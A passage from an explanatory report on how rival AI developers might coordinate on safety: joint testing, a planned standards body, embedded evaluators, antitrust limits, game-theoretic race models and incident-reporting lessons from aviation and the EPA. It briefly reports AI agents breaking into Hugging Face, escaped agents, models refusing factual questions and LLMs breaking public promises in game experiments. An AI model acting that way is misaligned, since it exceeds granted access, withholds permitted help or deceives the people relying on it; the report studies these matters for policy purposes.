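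Both arguments have some merit, but they also suit the Forum's members, who would prefer fewer legal duties. If near-misses go only to a private channel, regulators depend on developers to tell them about emerging patterns. The Forum's complaint about deadlines that leave no time to analyse the cause is weaker against a law like California's, which requires a short statement of what happened and lets the developer amend it later.

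### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other had already released. They gave each other access through their ordinary developer APIs, relaxed some of the safeguards around the models, and published their findings that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following operators' instructions when users gave conflicting ones. It also found that they were easier to jailbreak than o3 and often declined to answer factual questions when unsure.

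A rival is an unusually capable tester because it has built similar systems and has private tests that the other company's model was not trained to pass. It also has a commercial interest in finding faults, though this matters less when both companies test and publish. The exercise was a modest commitment, however, because the models were already on sale, so no result could have delayed a release. It isn't publicly clear whether the two companies have repeated it.

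In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly summary by the law firm Fladgate. This would require much more of developers, because the tester would see a competitor's product before customers did and, if the release had to wait for the results, would have some control over its timing. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, argued that developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating.

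### The reported standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly planned a joint body to set safety standards, but as of 4 December 2026 no first-hand announcement had confirmed that they had founded it. The Information first reported the plan on 24 September 2026 in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the matter, who said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) repeated the story four days later in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and noted that her outlet had not verified it.

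The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had suggested something similar in July. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would begin with voluntary pre-release reviews and might later make them a condition of selling a model. The September plan keeps the industry's role but drops federal oversight.

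The companies seem to have dropped it out of necessity. The fullest account is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, on a Chinese financial news site. The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

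The planned body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report incidents, work out how they should carry out their earlier promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also run tests itself. Some members thought the Commerce Department's testing centre lacked the resources for the job, but they had not settled how to divide the work with the centre.

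The rules for joining were also undecided, and the accounts include none for leaving. The body would set the standards for which models need assessment. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models (which anyone can download and run) in the first round, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Stan reports that the plan did not set out any enforcement powers, so it is hard to see how the body could apply its standards to a company that had never joined. FINRA doesn't have this problem, since US law requires most brokers to belong to it.

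Some people in the industry worry that the body would become a barrier to entry, because three large companies would write its standards with little input from smaller rivals and open-model developers. The independence of the auditors it certifies is another difficulty. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, was reportedly a candidate for scientific adviser, although 李 notes that the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If she took the job, she would advise a body that might certify her own organisation.

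### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a long period, with access similar to an employee's, instead of receiving one model for a few weeks. Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to it. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work.

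METR's team at Anthropic has six members. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. In these conversations, an engineer might mention a problem, such as a monitoring system that keeps failing, that an outsider may not know to request documents about.

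METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, also reports that the company has no veto. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege and some details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

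The exception for privileged material could be large. Companies often have lawyers direct their investigations of serious incidents, and a report written for those lawyers may be privileged. METR would then have to establish what happened from logs and interviews, or publish an account without the most useful part.

Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without permission. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. So it matters which level the "independent evaluators" of an Anthropic model worked at. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company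 that OpenAI's agents broke into.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR has quite similar access but not the same authority, because a bank can't remove its inspectors and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. CNA and UA.News don't report who can end the arrangement or how much notice they must give. Since the team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers, the company could presumably cut off its access within hours, whatever the contract's terms. METR's main protection would be its ability to announce that it had been shut out and publish what it already knew, within the agreed limits.

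OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. Its November agreements with METR and three other evaluators are the main sign of progress, but they base access on what each assessment needs, which sounds more like a series of projects than a permanent team. It is also unclear who can end the agreements. METR now works with both companies, which should help it compare their safety practices. But this also makes one small nonprofit important to the oversight of two of the largest developers, and losing either relationship would hurt it.

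### Why agreeing to test is safer than agreeing to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As the legal publication Lawfare explains, courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning they condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Agreements to limit output can fall into this group.

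The difference is easier to see with an example. Suppose Tarn has a rival called Osk, and the two companies consider three agreements:

1. Each will test the other's next model and share the results. Both can still release whatever they like, whenever they like. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the main worry would be that the companies might learn about each other's products and release plans.
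2. Neither will release a model until the other has finished testing it. This affects when customers can buy the products. The companies could argue that it works like an ordinary safety standard, but they would be taking a greater legal risk.
3. Neither will train a more capable model for a year. This directly limits what both companies offer. If a court treated it as a restriction on output, it might never consider whether the pause made anyone safer.

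A further problem with the third agreement is that making it more credible also increases its legal risk. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Those details make the companies more likely to keep to the pause, but they also make it look more like an agreement between competitors about when to release products. A vague promise to be careful carries less legal risk, but it gives Tarn little reason to believe that Osk will stop.

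The Forum's agreement is near the safer end of this range. Its narrow categories and restricted uses serve partly as antitrust safeguards, since a list of jailbreaks contains nothing about prices or launch dates. Sharing information about dangerous capabilities needs more care, because competitors who are warned that an unreleased model is very good at hacking also learn something about a coming product.

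### The lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

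The plaintiffs rely largely on public statements. Amodei called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down in an essay, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to show that this amounts to an agreement in the legal sense. Three executives endorsing an essay is different from four companies agreeing on a date, a limit or a method of checking. The July statement shows why the companies might want a pact, since none of them wanted to slow down alone, but it also helps their defense because it asked the government to support a global effort. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs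 don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or to any company slowing down on its own.

Even a weak lawsuit can affect behaviour. A company lawyer who has read the complaint might advise executives to stop discussing the pace of development with competitors, and perhaps to be wary of discussing testing too, because a conversation about which tests a model must pass before release can easily turn into one about when to release it.

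### A waiver, or the accord

Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). He wrote that officials wouldn't need to take part but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

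Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or leading companies protecting their position against newcomers. His view matters more than usual because the FTC's chairman also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which deals with the companies that signed the accord.

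A waiver from the FTC would also have limited effect. The agency can decide not to bring a case, but subscribers like the four in California could still sue. Protection from private lawsuits would generally need an act of Congress.

Altman answered that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. That is plausible for much of the work described here. Anthropic didn't need an agreement with a competitor to give METR six desks, and OpenAI didn't need one to hire its four evaluators. His answer is less plausible for a common standard for deciding when models are safe to release, and it doesn't help at all with a coordinated pause.

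In the White House accord, signed eleven days after the lawsuit was filed, the signatories agreed to meet regularly about standards. If someone challenged those meetings on antitrust grounds, the companies could also point out that they had made the commitment publicly, with the president's support, and that it concerned safety controls, which might help them show a legitimate purpose. But press accounts of the accord mention no antitrust exemption, and encouragement from officials doesn't normally make an unlawful agreement lawful.

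The protection is therefore likely to depend on what the companies discuss. Comparing methods for detecting an escaped agent, as they might do to prepare the minimum standards due in January, should be fairly safe. If they also agreed that nobody would release a new model until every signatory met the standards, they would be much closer to the kind of agreement the subscribers are suing over.

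## Formal models of joining, free riding and sanctions

An agreement between rival developers can be legal and still fail, because too few join or because those that join don't keep to it. Economists and game theorists study both problems with small mathematical models in which each developer does whatever benefits it most, given what the others do. Free riding, where a developer benefits from its rivals' tests and incident reports without doing any of its own, is a recurring difficulty. The models help identify what must be true for developers to keep an agreement, but they can't predict what Google or Anthropic will do.

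### A race between two developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two companies racing to dominate an area of AI. In every round, each company either takes precautions (SAFE) or skips them (UNSAFE). Precautions cost *c* per round and reduce a company's speed from *s* to 1. The companies divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds.

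Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer from earlier sections, is racing its rival Osk, with *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. If both play SAFE, each gets half of *b*, or 2, which leaves 1 after subtracting *c*. If only Osk skips precautions, Osk gets 2.4 and Tarn gets the remaining 1.6, which leaves Tarn 0.6 after subtracting *c*. If both skip precautions, each gets 2.

These sums are tiny compared with the prize *B*, which goes to the company that finishes first, or to both equally if they tie. If the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds at the safe speed, two safe companies that share the prize each gain 50 per round from it. An unsafe company that beats a safe one takes the whole prize and finishes sooner, so it gains 150 per round. Two unsafe companies each gain 75 per round. However, an unsafe company may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The last column of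 the table uses a 50% probability of disaster.

| Tarn plays | Osk plays | Tarn's market payoff per round | Tarn's average payoff per round with the prize and the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | 1 | 51 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | 2.4 | 76.2 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | 2 | 38.5 |

Tarn and Osk each earn more by skipping precautions, whatever the other does. So both skip them and earn 38.5 each, although they would have earned 51 each if both had taken precautions.

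This trap, where private interest conflicts with the common interest, exists only when the risk is in a middle range. With these numbers, that range is a disaster probability between about 33% and 78%. Above it, companies choose precautions without outside pressure. Below it, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones, so in the model, skipping precautions is better for everybody.

The trap might be less severe in practice, because the game gives a safe company no prize even if its unsafe rival has a disaster. If Tarn could win the prize whenever Osk's model failed, staying safe against an unsafe Osk would be worth about 50.6 at a 50% risk, more than the 38.5 from being unsafe too, so Tarn would have a reason to stay safe and wait.

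Han and colleagues found that adding a tit-for-tat strategy, where each company starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, didn't help solve the problem. This is probably because an unsafe rival keeps its first-round lead and wins the whole prize, so retaliation comes too late.

### Punishing everyone, or only those that promised

In the model, punishment slows both the company being punished and the company that punishes it. In practice, a company might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it. Suppose Tarn punishes Osk, and Osk's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing Osk lowers Tarn's speed from 1 to 0.7, Tarn is now faster than Osk. If it lowers Tarn's speed from 1 to 0, Tarn stops while Osk is still moving.

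If companies punish all unsafe behaviour, they can prevent it even where the risk is low and the behaviour is beneficial in the model, which the group calls over-regulation. Rewards avoid this problem. In the 2020 paper, safe companies could speed one another up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, and in several scenarios this encouraged safe choices without suppressing useful risk-taking. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of safety information is roughly this kind of reward, although it makes members better informed and not necessarily faster.

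*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) then added a stage before the race, in which each company can offer to commit to SAFE. The commitment stands only if both companies agree. If a company commits and then plays UNSAFE, its partner or an outside institution can punish it. A company that refuses to commit is free to play SAFE or UNSAFE.

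A reckless company can refuse to commit, but most of the companies willing to commit then play UNSAFE too. If Osk refuses, Tarn also races, and Osk earns 38.5 instead of the 76.2 it would get by racing against a careful opponent. Osk could have had 51, minus any cost of making the commitment, by agreeing. If the risk of disaster is only 20%, however, two unsafe companies earn 61.6 each, so both do better by refusing. Companies therefore commit when the risk is high and refuse when it is low, without a regulator having to know the risk in advance.

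Han and colleagues calculated how a population of 100 companies would behave if companies tended to copy whichever strategies earned most. Voluntary commitments did better than punishing everyone in two situations. At low risk, when punishment was effective and reduced the punisher's earnings only slightly, commitments left useful risk-taking alone. At intermediate risk, when punishment greatly reduced the punisher's earnings, commitments reduced unsafe behaviour. At high risk the two systems gave similar results, since companies were mostly safe under either.

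Institutional punishment gave similar results, and weaker punishment made commitments less effective in the middle range. Han (2022) summarises the comparison in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* and notes that the work covers only companies that are always safe or always unsafe. A real developer might test carefully for biological risks but skimp on testing its agents.

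The result requires someone to notice a breach and punish it. In the model, a partner sees unsafe behaviour and punishes it in the next round. When punishment was inefficient, some companies committed and then cheated. Companies signed the White House accord publicly, but it lacks the penalty that deters cheating in the model.

The model also has only two companies. Tarn can respond to a rival's refusal by racing, but a real developer with five rivals competes against all of them with the same AI system. If four sign and one refuses, it can't drop its safety precautions against only the one that refused. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results with more players, but they left commitments among larger groups to future work.

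### When a disaster hits everyone

In Han's model, a company that causes a disaster loses its own earnings, but nobody else is harmed. The conclusion about over-regulation depends heavily on this assumption. At a 20% risk, two unsafe companies earn 10.6 more per round than two safe ones. If the expected harm to outsiders from each company's risk-taking exceeded that amount, the ranking would reverse and the supposed over-regulation would be sensible policy.

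In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each choose how fast to advance their capabilities, while safety knowledge improves at its own steady rate. There is no risk of disaster until the leading company's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and then the risk grows with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

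When the danger is low, the companies race and would break any promise to keep to a safe pace. When the danger is high, they can keep to a safe pace out of self-interest, and permanent racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable, and which one happens depends on what each company expects the other to do.

One of their examples lies in this middle region. If the companies start level and both pace, each earns 0.40 times its initial rate of profit over the long run, after discounting. If both race, each earns about 0.345. Both would therefore prefer that both pace. But if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns only about 0.340, so it has no reason to slow down first.

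A public accord without penalties could be useful in this situation if it convinces each company that the other will slow down, because keeping the promise then becomes the profitable choice. The same accord would achieve nothing if the danger were low, because each company would gain by breaking it. So whether penalties are necessary depends partly on how dangerous developers believe the technology is, and they disagree about that.

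Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much less optimistic. He models three developers that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. He assumes that without restraint each would use 50% of its computing power to make models more capable. Each developer gets the full benefit of going faster but counts only a third of the danger it adds.

Gan calculates how large a reduction in danger would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, where 0.01 is roughly a one-percentage-point chance of catastrophe when the total is small. A single racing developer would need a reduction of 0.083. Three developers deciding together would need only 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much. If these figures are applied loosely to a 30-day testing period, many tests would be worthwhile for the industry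 as a whole but not for any developer acting alone.

If one of the three developers in the model alone cuts capability research to the level they would choose jointly, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas a rule binding all three would lower it to 6%. The lone developer achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold, since each would gain by speeding up again.

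Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from his model's setup, because research determines speed and the accord doesn't limit research. His estimate of its audits' potential effect is more informative. If the audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the developers would also race faster.

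Gan took the assumed 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he starts from 25%, a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4%. But if the starting risk is below about 12%, he can't make the model produce the 50% research share he assumed. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, which might give a developer another reason to spend less on research. The direction of his results is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

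### Progress that rivals can't see

Companies in the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's model see each other's progress immediately. In another version, each company keeps its newest model internal for a fixed time before release, so a company that breaks a promise to pace can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle region, companies can sustain pacing only if this delay is below a certain length, because above it a company gains by cheating. When the danger is high enough, companies can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

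This is an argument for testing models while they are still internal, even if the testers cannot stop a release. An evaluator inside a company, such as METR at Anthropic, could shorten the period in which a rival doesn't know how capable an unreleased model is. But the evaluator would have to be free to disclose that information, and the company may want to keep it secret.

The time available to catch a cheater may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause advanced AI and monitor each other. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so either could break out more quickly later. In one example, cooperation is possible until about month 19. If the countries also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, it remains possible until month 25 or 26, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost month 32.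 The exact months depend on the example, but any scheme that restrains companies with growing data centres has a similar problem, because monitoring that is good enough in the first year may be too slow by the third.

### How many developers will join

In the standard economic analysis of environmental treaties with more than two parties, an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) traces both conditions to 1983 work on cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues. Scott Barrett later applied them to environmental treaties, where, as with cartels, no authority can force anyone to join. The analysis usually has two stages, in which countries first decide whether to join and then choose how much to pollute.

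Suppose there are six developers, and each one that joins a testing and reporting scheme gives all six, including itself, a benefit of 1. Other developers might, for example, read its published findings and fix the same fault. Joining uses resources worth 2.5, so a developer that joins gains 1 from its own participation but ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had stayed out. This is true however many others join, because it would receive their benefits anyway. Nobody joins, although the six would gain 3.5 each if they all did.

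A minimum participation clause changes this. Suppose the clause requires three participants for the scheme to start and suspends everyone's duties if the number later falls below three. Exactly three developers then join. Each gets 3 and gives up 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one left, the scheme would stop and that developer would gain nothing, so all three stay. A fourth developer would gain 1.5 by joining but already gains 3 as an outsider, so it stays out.

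| Participants required | Gain for each participant | Gain for each outsider | Total gain for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | No outsiders | 21 |

A clause requiring two participants would fail, because each would lose 0.5. Requiring all six gives the best result, but then one refusal stops the scheme. Identical developers would have no reason to refuse, since each would give up a gain of 3.5. But real developers differ. If one had costs of 6.5, because it had more secrets to protect or more releases to delay, it would lose 0.5 by joining, and its refusal would deprive each of the others of a gain of 3.5. Meta declined to sign the European code of practice, so a clause requiring every developer to sign could have let one company block the code for everybody.

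Uncertainty has a similar effect. If each of the six developers is 90% likely to agree, independently of the others, all six agree only 53% of the time, while at least five agree 89% of the time. But if the clause requires five, each developer would prefer to be the one left out, because it would gain 5 instead of 2.5. The analysis treats the developers as identical, so it predicts how many join but not which ones. In practice, they may all wait for somebody else to sign.

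As with the European code, it matters more which developers join than how many. Three small companies with harmless models could satisfy a clause requiring three members, while the developers of the most dangerous models stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change dealt with this problem by requiring 55 parties to join before it took effect, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A testing scheme could likewise require participants that together hold a stated share of the computing power used for frontier models, if outsiders could measure that share.

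The example also depends on the clause still applying after the scheme has started. If it applied only at the start, one of three participants could leave the next day and gain 2 from the other two, instead of 0.5 by staying. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty between countries doesn't end merely because membership falls below the number it needed to begin, unless the treaty says otherwise. An agreement between companies would have to specify what happens in that case.

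Even a clause on departures might not cover a participant that stays but stops doing the work. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models how groups form and break up, and distinguishes agreements that any member can leave from those that end only by unanimous consent. It acknowledges that the model leaves out members that can't leave but don't comply. This omission is serious for AI testing because a participant can quietly reduce testers' access.

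New companies create another difficulty. If a seventh developer arrives after all six have joined, it gains 6 as an outsider, while each participant gains 3.5, and it can release its models without waiting for tests. If the clause required every frontier developer to join, the newcomer's arrival alone could suspend the scheme. In Gan's model, the share of computing power that developers put into capability research also rises with their number, from 11% with two developers to 50% with three and 95%, the most the model allows, with four or five. These figures assume that each added developer carries a smaller share of the total danger. If each one's own danger stays fixed, individual developers may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

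Keeping the benefits among participants makes joining much more attractive. Suppose participants share their findings only with one another. When three of the six developers participate, an outsider now gains nothing, so a fourth developer would gain 1.5 by joining, a fifth 2.5 and a sixth 3.5. All six join, provided that the first three are confident that the others among them will take part. The Frontier Model Forum shares information among its members in this way. But a developer that still stays out doesn't hear about faults that its own models may have, and the public bears some of that risk.

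### Promises that depend on other promises

A minimum participation clause sets the same threshold for every developer. Developers could instead each set their own. Suppose three of the six agree to take part if there are at least three participants in total, and the other three agree only if there are six. If all six file their declarations, every condition is met and all of them are bound. If one of the second three refuses, the other two in that group are not bound because their condition is not met, but the first three are still bound and gain 0.5 each. They would have gained nothing under a single clause requiring six.

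Most of the conditional promises that developers have made depend instead on what their own models can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the actions in developers' safety frameworks are "if-then commitments", which trigger a response when a model reaches a certain level of capability. For example, Tarn might promise to stop developing a model if it could cause a severe new kind of cyberattack. This promise doesn't depend on what Osk does, so it gives Tarn no assurance that Osk would stop too.

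*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a proposal that combines the two. Each developer signs a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, which tests all of their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer promises to pause certain work if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Tarn would not fall behind Osk by failing a test, because Osk would have to pause as well.

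However, Osk now has to pause because of a fault in another developer's model, and it may suspect Tarn of failing on purpose when Tarn is behind. The paper also warns that the cross-commitment could carry the same antitrust risk as a joint pause, even though the developers sign only with the auditor. A legally required pause would not carry this risk.

A universal legal requirement also solves the problem of joining, since companies can stay out only by leaving the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and the firms that build products on it. Left alone, they invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. Requiring the provider to pass an audit doesn't lower their combined investment, but an overly strict standard might make the provider leave the market. Designers of a compulsory scheme therefore still have to consider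 the cost of participation.

### Simulated promises

Researchers have recently used language models as the players in such games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested them on six standard games, including ones where players decide whether to volunteer for a task or how much to contribute to a common fund. Each model received a public announcement of what it would do, saw the other players' announcements, and then chose its real action in private. Breaking the promise carried no penalty beyond its effect on the game. According to the paper's subtitle, leading models "easily break public promises for self-interest".

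This is roughly what theory predicts for a promise with no penalty, no monitoring and no later rounds. The experimenters also assigned the announcements, so the models did not choose the promises they broke. A company that publicly signs an accord has a reputation to lose and will deal with the same rivals and officials again. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the weakness of bare promises than about how companies behave.

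It is also unclear whether language models understand these games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had them play an AI race with two to five players, in which a company can develop slowly and safely or go faster and risk losing its final reward. Models that recalled the rules well were sometimes bad at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change their choices, even under the same rules. The seven models tested also behaved very differently from one another, so a simulated industry might cooperate or collapse depending on which model plays the companies.

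*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an industry with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers. It is relevant to whether tests should be kept secret, though it doesn't examine voluntary pledges. When the evaluator withheld its test questions and how it weighted different abilities, the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction shrank on most tests but widened on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, so this result is a reason to study secret tests more closely but doesn't settle whether they work.

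Experiments with people may be a better guide than formal models to what makes a company give up on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' choices depended on what their opponent did, whether they were ahead or behind, and how the first round went. The analysis was exploratory rather than planned in advance, and the races were short. The findings still suggest a weakness in models that treat companies as identical. If falling behind makes companies take risks, those that are behind are the most likely to break a safety promise, and a scheme may need to monitor them more closely than the leader.

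### What silence tells outsiders

A developer that takes part in testing may still decide not to publish its results. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave a reason to expect that it would publish them. If buyers know that a seller has information about its product and can prove its claims, they will take silence as a sign of bad news.

Suppose six developers have safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0. If none of them publishes, outsiders assume that each has the average score, 50. The developers with 100, 80 and 60 therefore publish to show that they are above average. The average of those still silent is then 20, so the one with 40 publishes too. That lowers the average to 10, and the one with 20 publishes. Five developers have now disclosed their scores without a law requiring it, and outsiders can infer that the silent one has a score of 0.

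The argument fails if outsiders don't know who took the test. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having been tested, whatever its score would be, and an untested developer has nothing to publish. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad result or has no result, so they should value it at 40. Tested developers that score 60 or more still publish, but those that score 20 or 0 can stay silent and be valued at 40.

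Participation in the federal testing framework can stay secret, so outsiders can learn little from a developer's silence. Publishing a list of participants without their results would make silence more informative and reveal few technical secrets. But developers that expect a bad result might then be less willing to take the test. If testing is voluntary, outsiders would also have to interpret a developer's absence from the list.

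A developer's silence about incidents is even harder to interpret than its silence about tests. Outsiders may know that a developer ran a test, but they usually don't know whether one of its agents escaped. Most developers have nothing serious to report in a given week, so one that is hiding an incident looks much like the rest. A rule that gives leniency to the first to report, like the one for cartels, can give that developer a reason to come forward, but only if it thinks somebody else might report the same incident.

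Legal risk can also keep developers from reporting, however bad the news is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, cites evidence from cyber insurance that organisations conceal the findings of investigations for this reason, and predicts the same with AI. If careful companies stay silent because their lawyers advise it, outsiders learn less from any company's silence, and careless companies become harder to identify.

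The little evidence on voluntary disclosure fits these exceptions better than the original argument. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined two voluntary incident databases and found that neither offered an incentive to report, which makes under-reporting likely. *FLARE-AI* (2026) found little sign that developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaws.

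## What other industries show

Much of the evidence on what makes people and companies admit mistakes comes from outside AI. Pilots in the United States have reported their own errors to a neutral body since the 1970s. Factories have disclosed their breaches of environmental law in return for smaller fines, and cartel members have confessed to escape prosecution. Thousands of manufacturers have joined voluntary programmes, so researchers can compare them with similar companies that stayed out.

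### Pilots and the ten-day report

The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, began inviting voluntary safety reports in April 1975. Within four months it had arranged for the space agency NASA to receive them instead, because it believed people would report more if their regulator never learned who they were. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. It has received over 1.5 million reports, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod.

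The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system in which pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers or anyone else can report an actual or potential safety problem to NASA. The form has a strip with the reporter's details, which NASA stamps with the time and returns as proof of filing, normally without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes anything that could identify the people involved. It publishes its findings and quickly passes on urgent warnings.

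People who report get two kinds of protection. The FAA won't ask NASA for the reports or use them in enforcement, and it waives the penalty if it learns of the violation some other way. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these are true:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
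3. The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude on 1 March, realises it that evening and reports it on 8 March. If the FAA discovers the error from radar records in April, she keeps her licence. If she waits until the FAA contacts her, she is too late, so she has to report before she knows whether anybody else noticed. An older version of the rule always counted the 10 days from the flight, according to AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report*, which was hard on pilots who learned of a mistake later. A deadline counted from the event would also be hard on AI developers, since an agent can do something wrong weeks before anyone reads its logs.

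It is hard to know how many accidents the system has prevented, because everyone in US aviation could use it from the start, leaving no comparable group without it, and better aircraft and training also made flying safer. Michal Tamuz studied a narrower question in *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987). After the FAA introduced software that automatically detected when aircraft came too close together, voluntary reports of such events increased. People who thought the FAA would probably catch them had more reason to want the protection that came with reporting.

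These rules protect individuals, and a pilot's licence has no real equivalent in an AI company. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines and other companies that lets them avoid a fine if they disclose a violation before the agency learns of it and then fix the cause. A scheme for developers would probably look more like that one. But engineers and safety researchers at AI companies see many things that their managers might not report, and a neutral body could take reports from them, as NASA does from pilots.

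### The EPA's discount for disclosure

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Its civil penalties normally have two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the law, such as the money it saved by not installing a filter. The other punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. A company that meets all nine conditions of the agency's audit policy pays none of the second part, and one that meets all of them except having found the violation through a systematic check pays a quarter of it.

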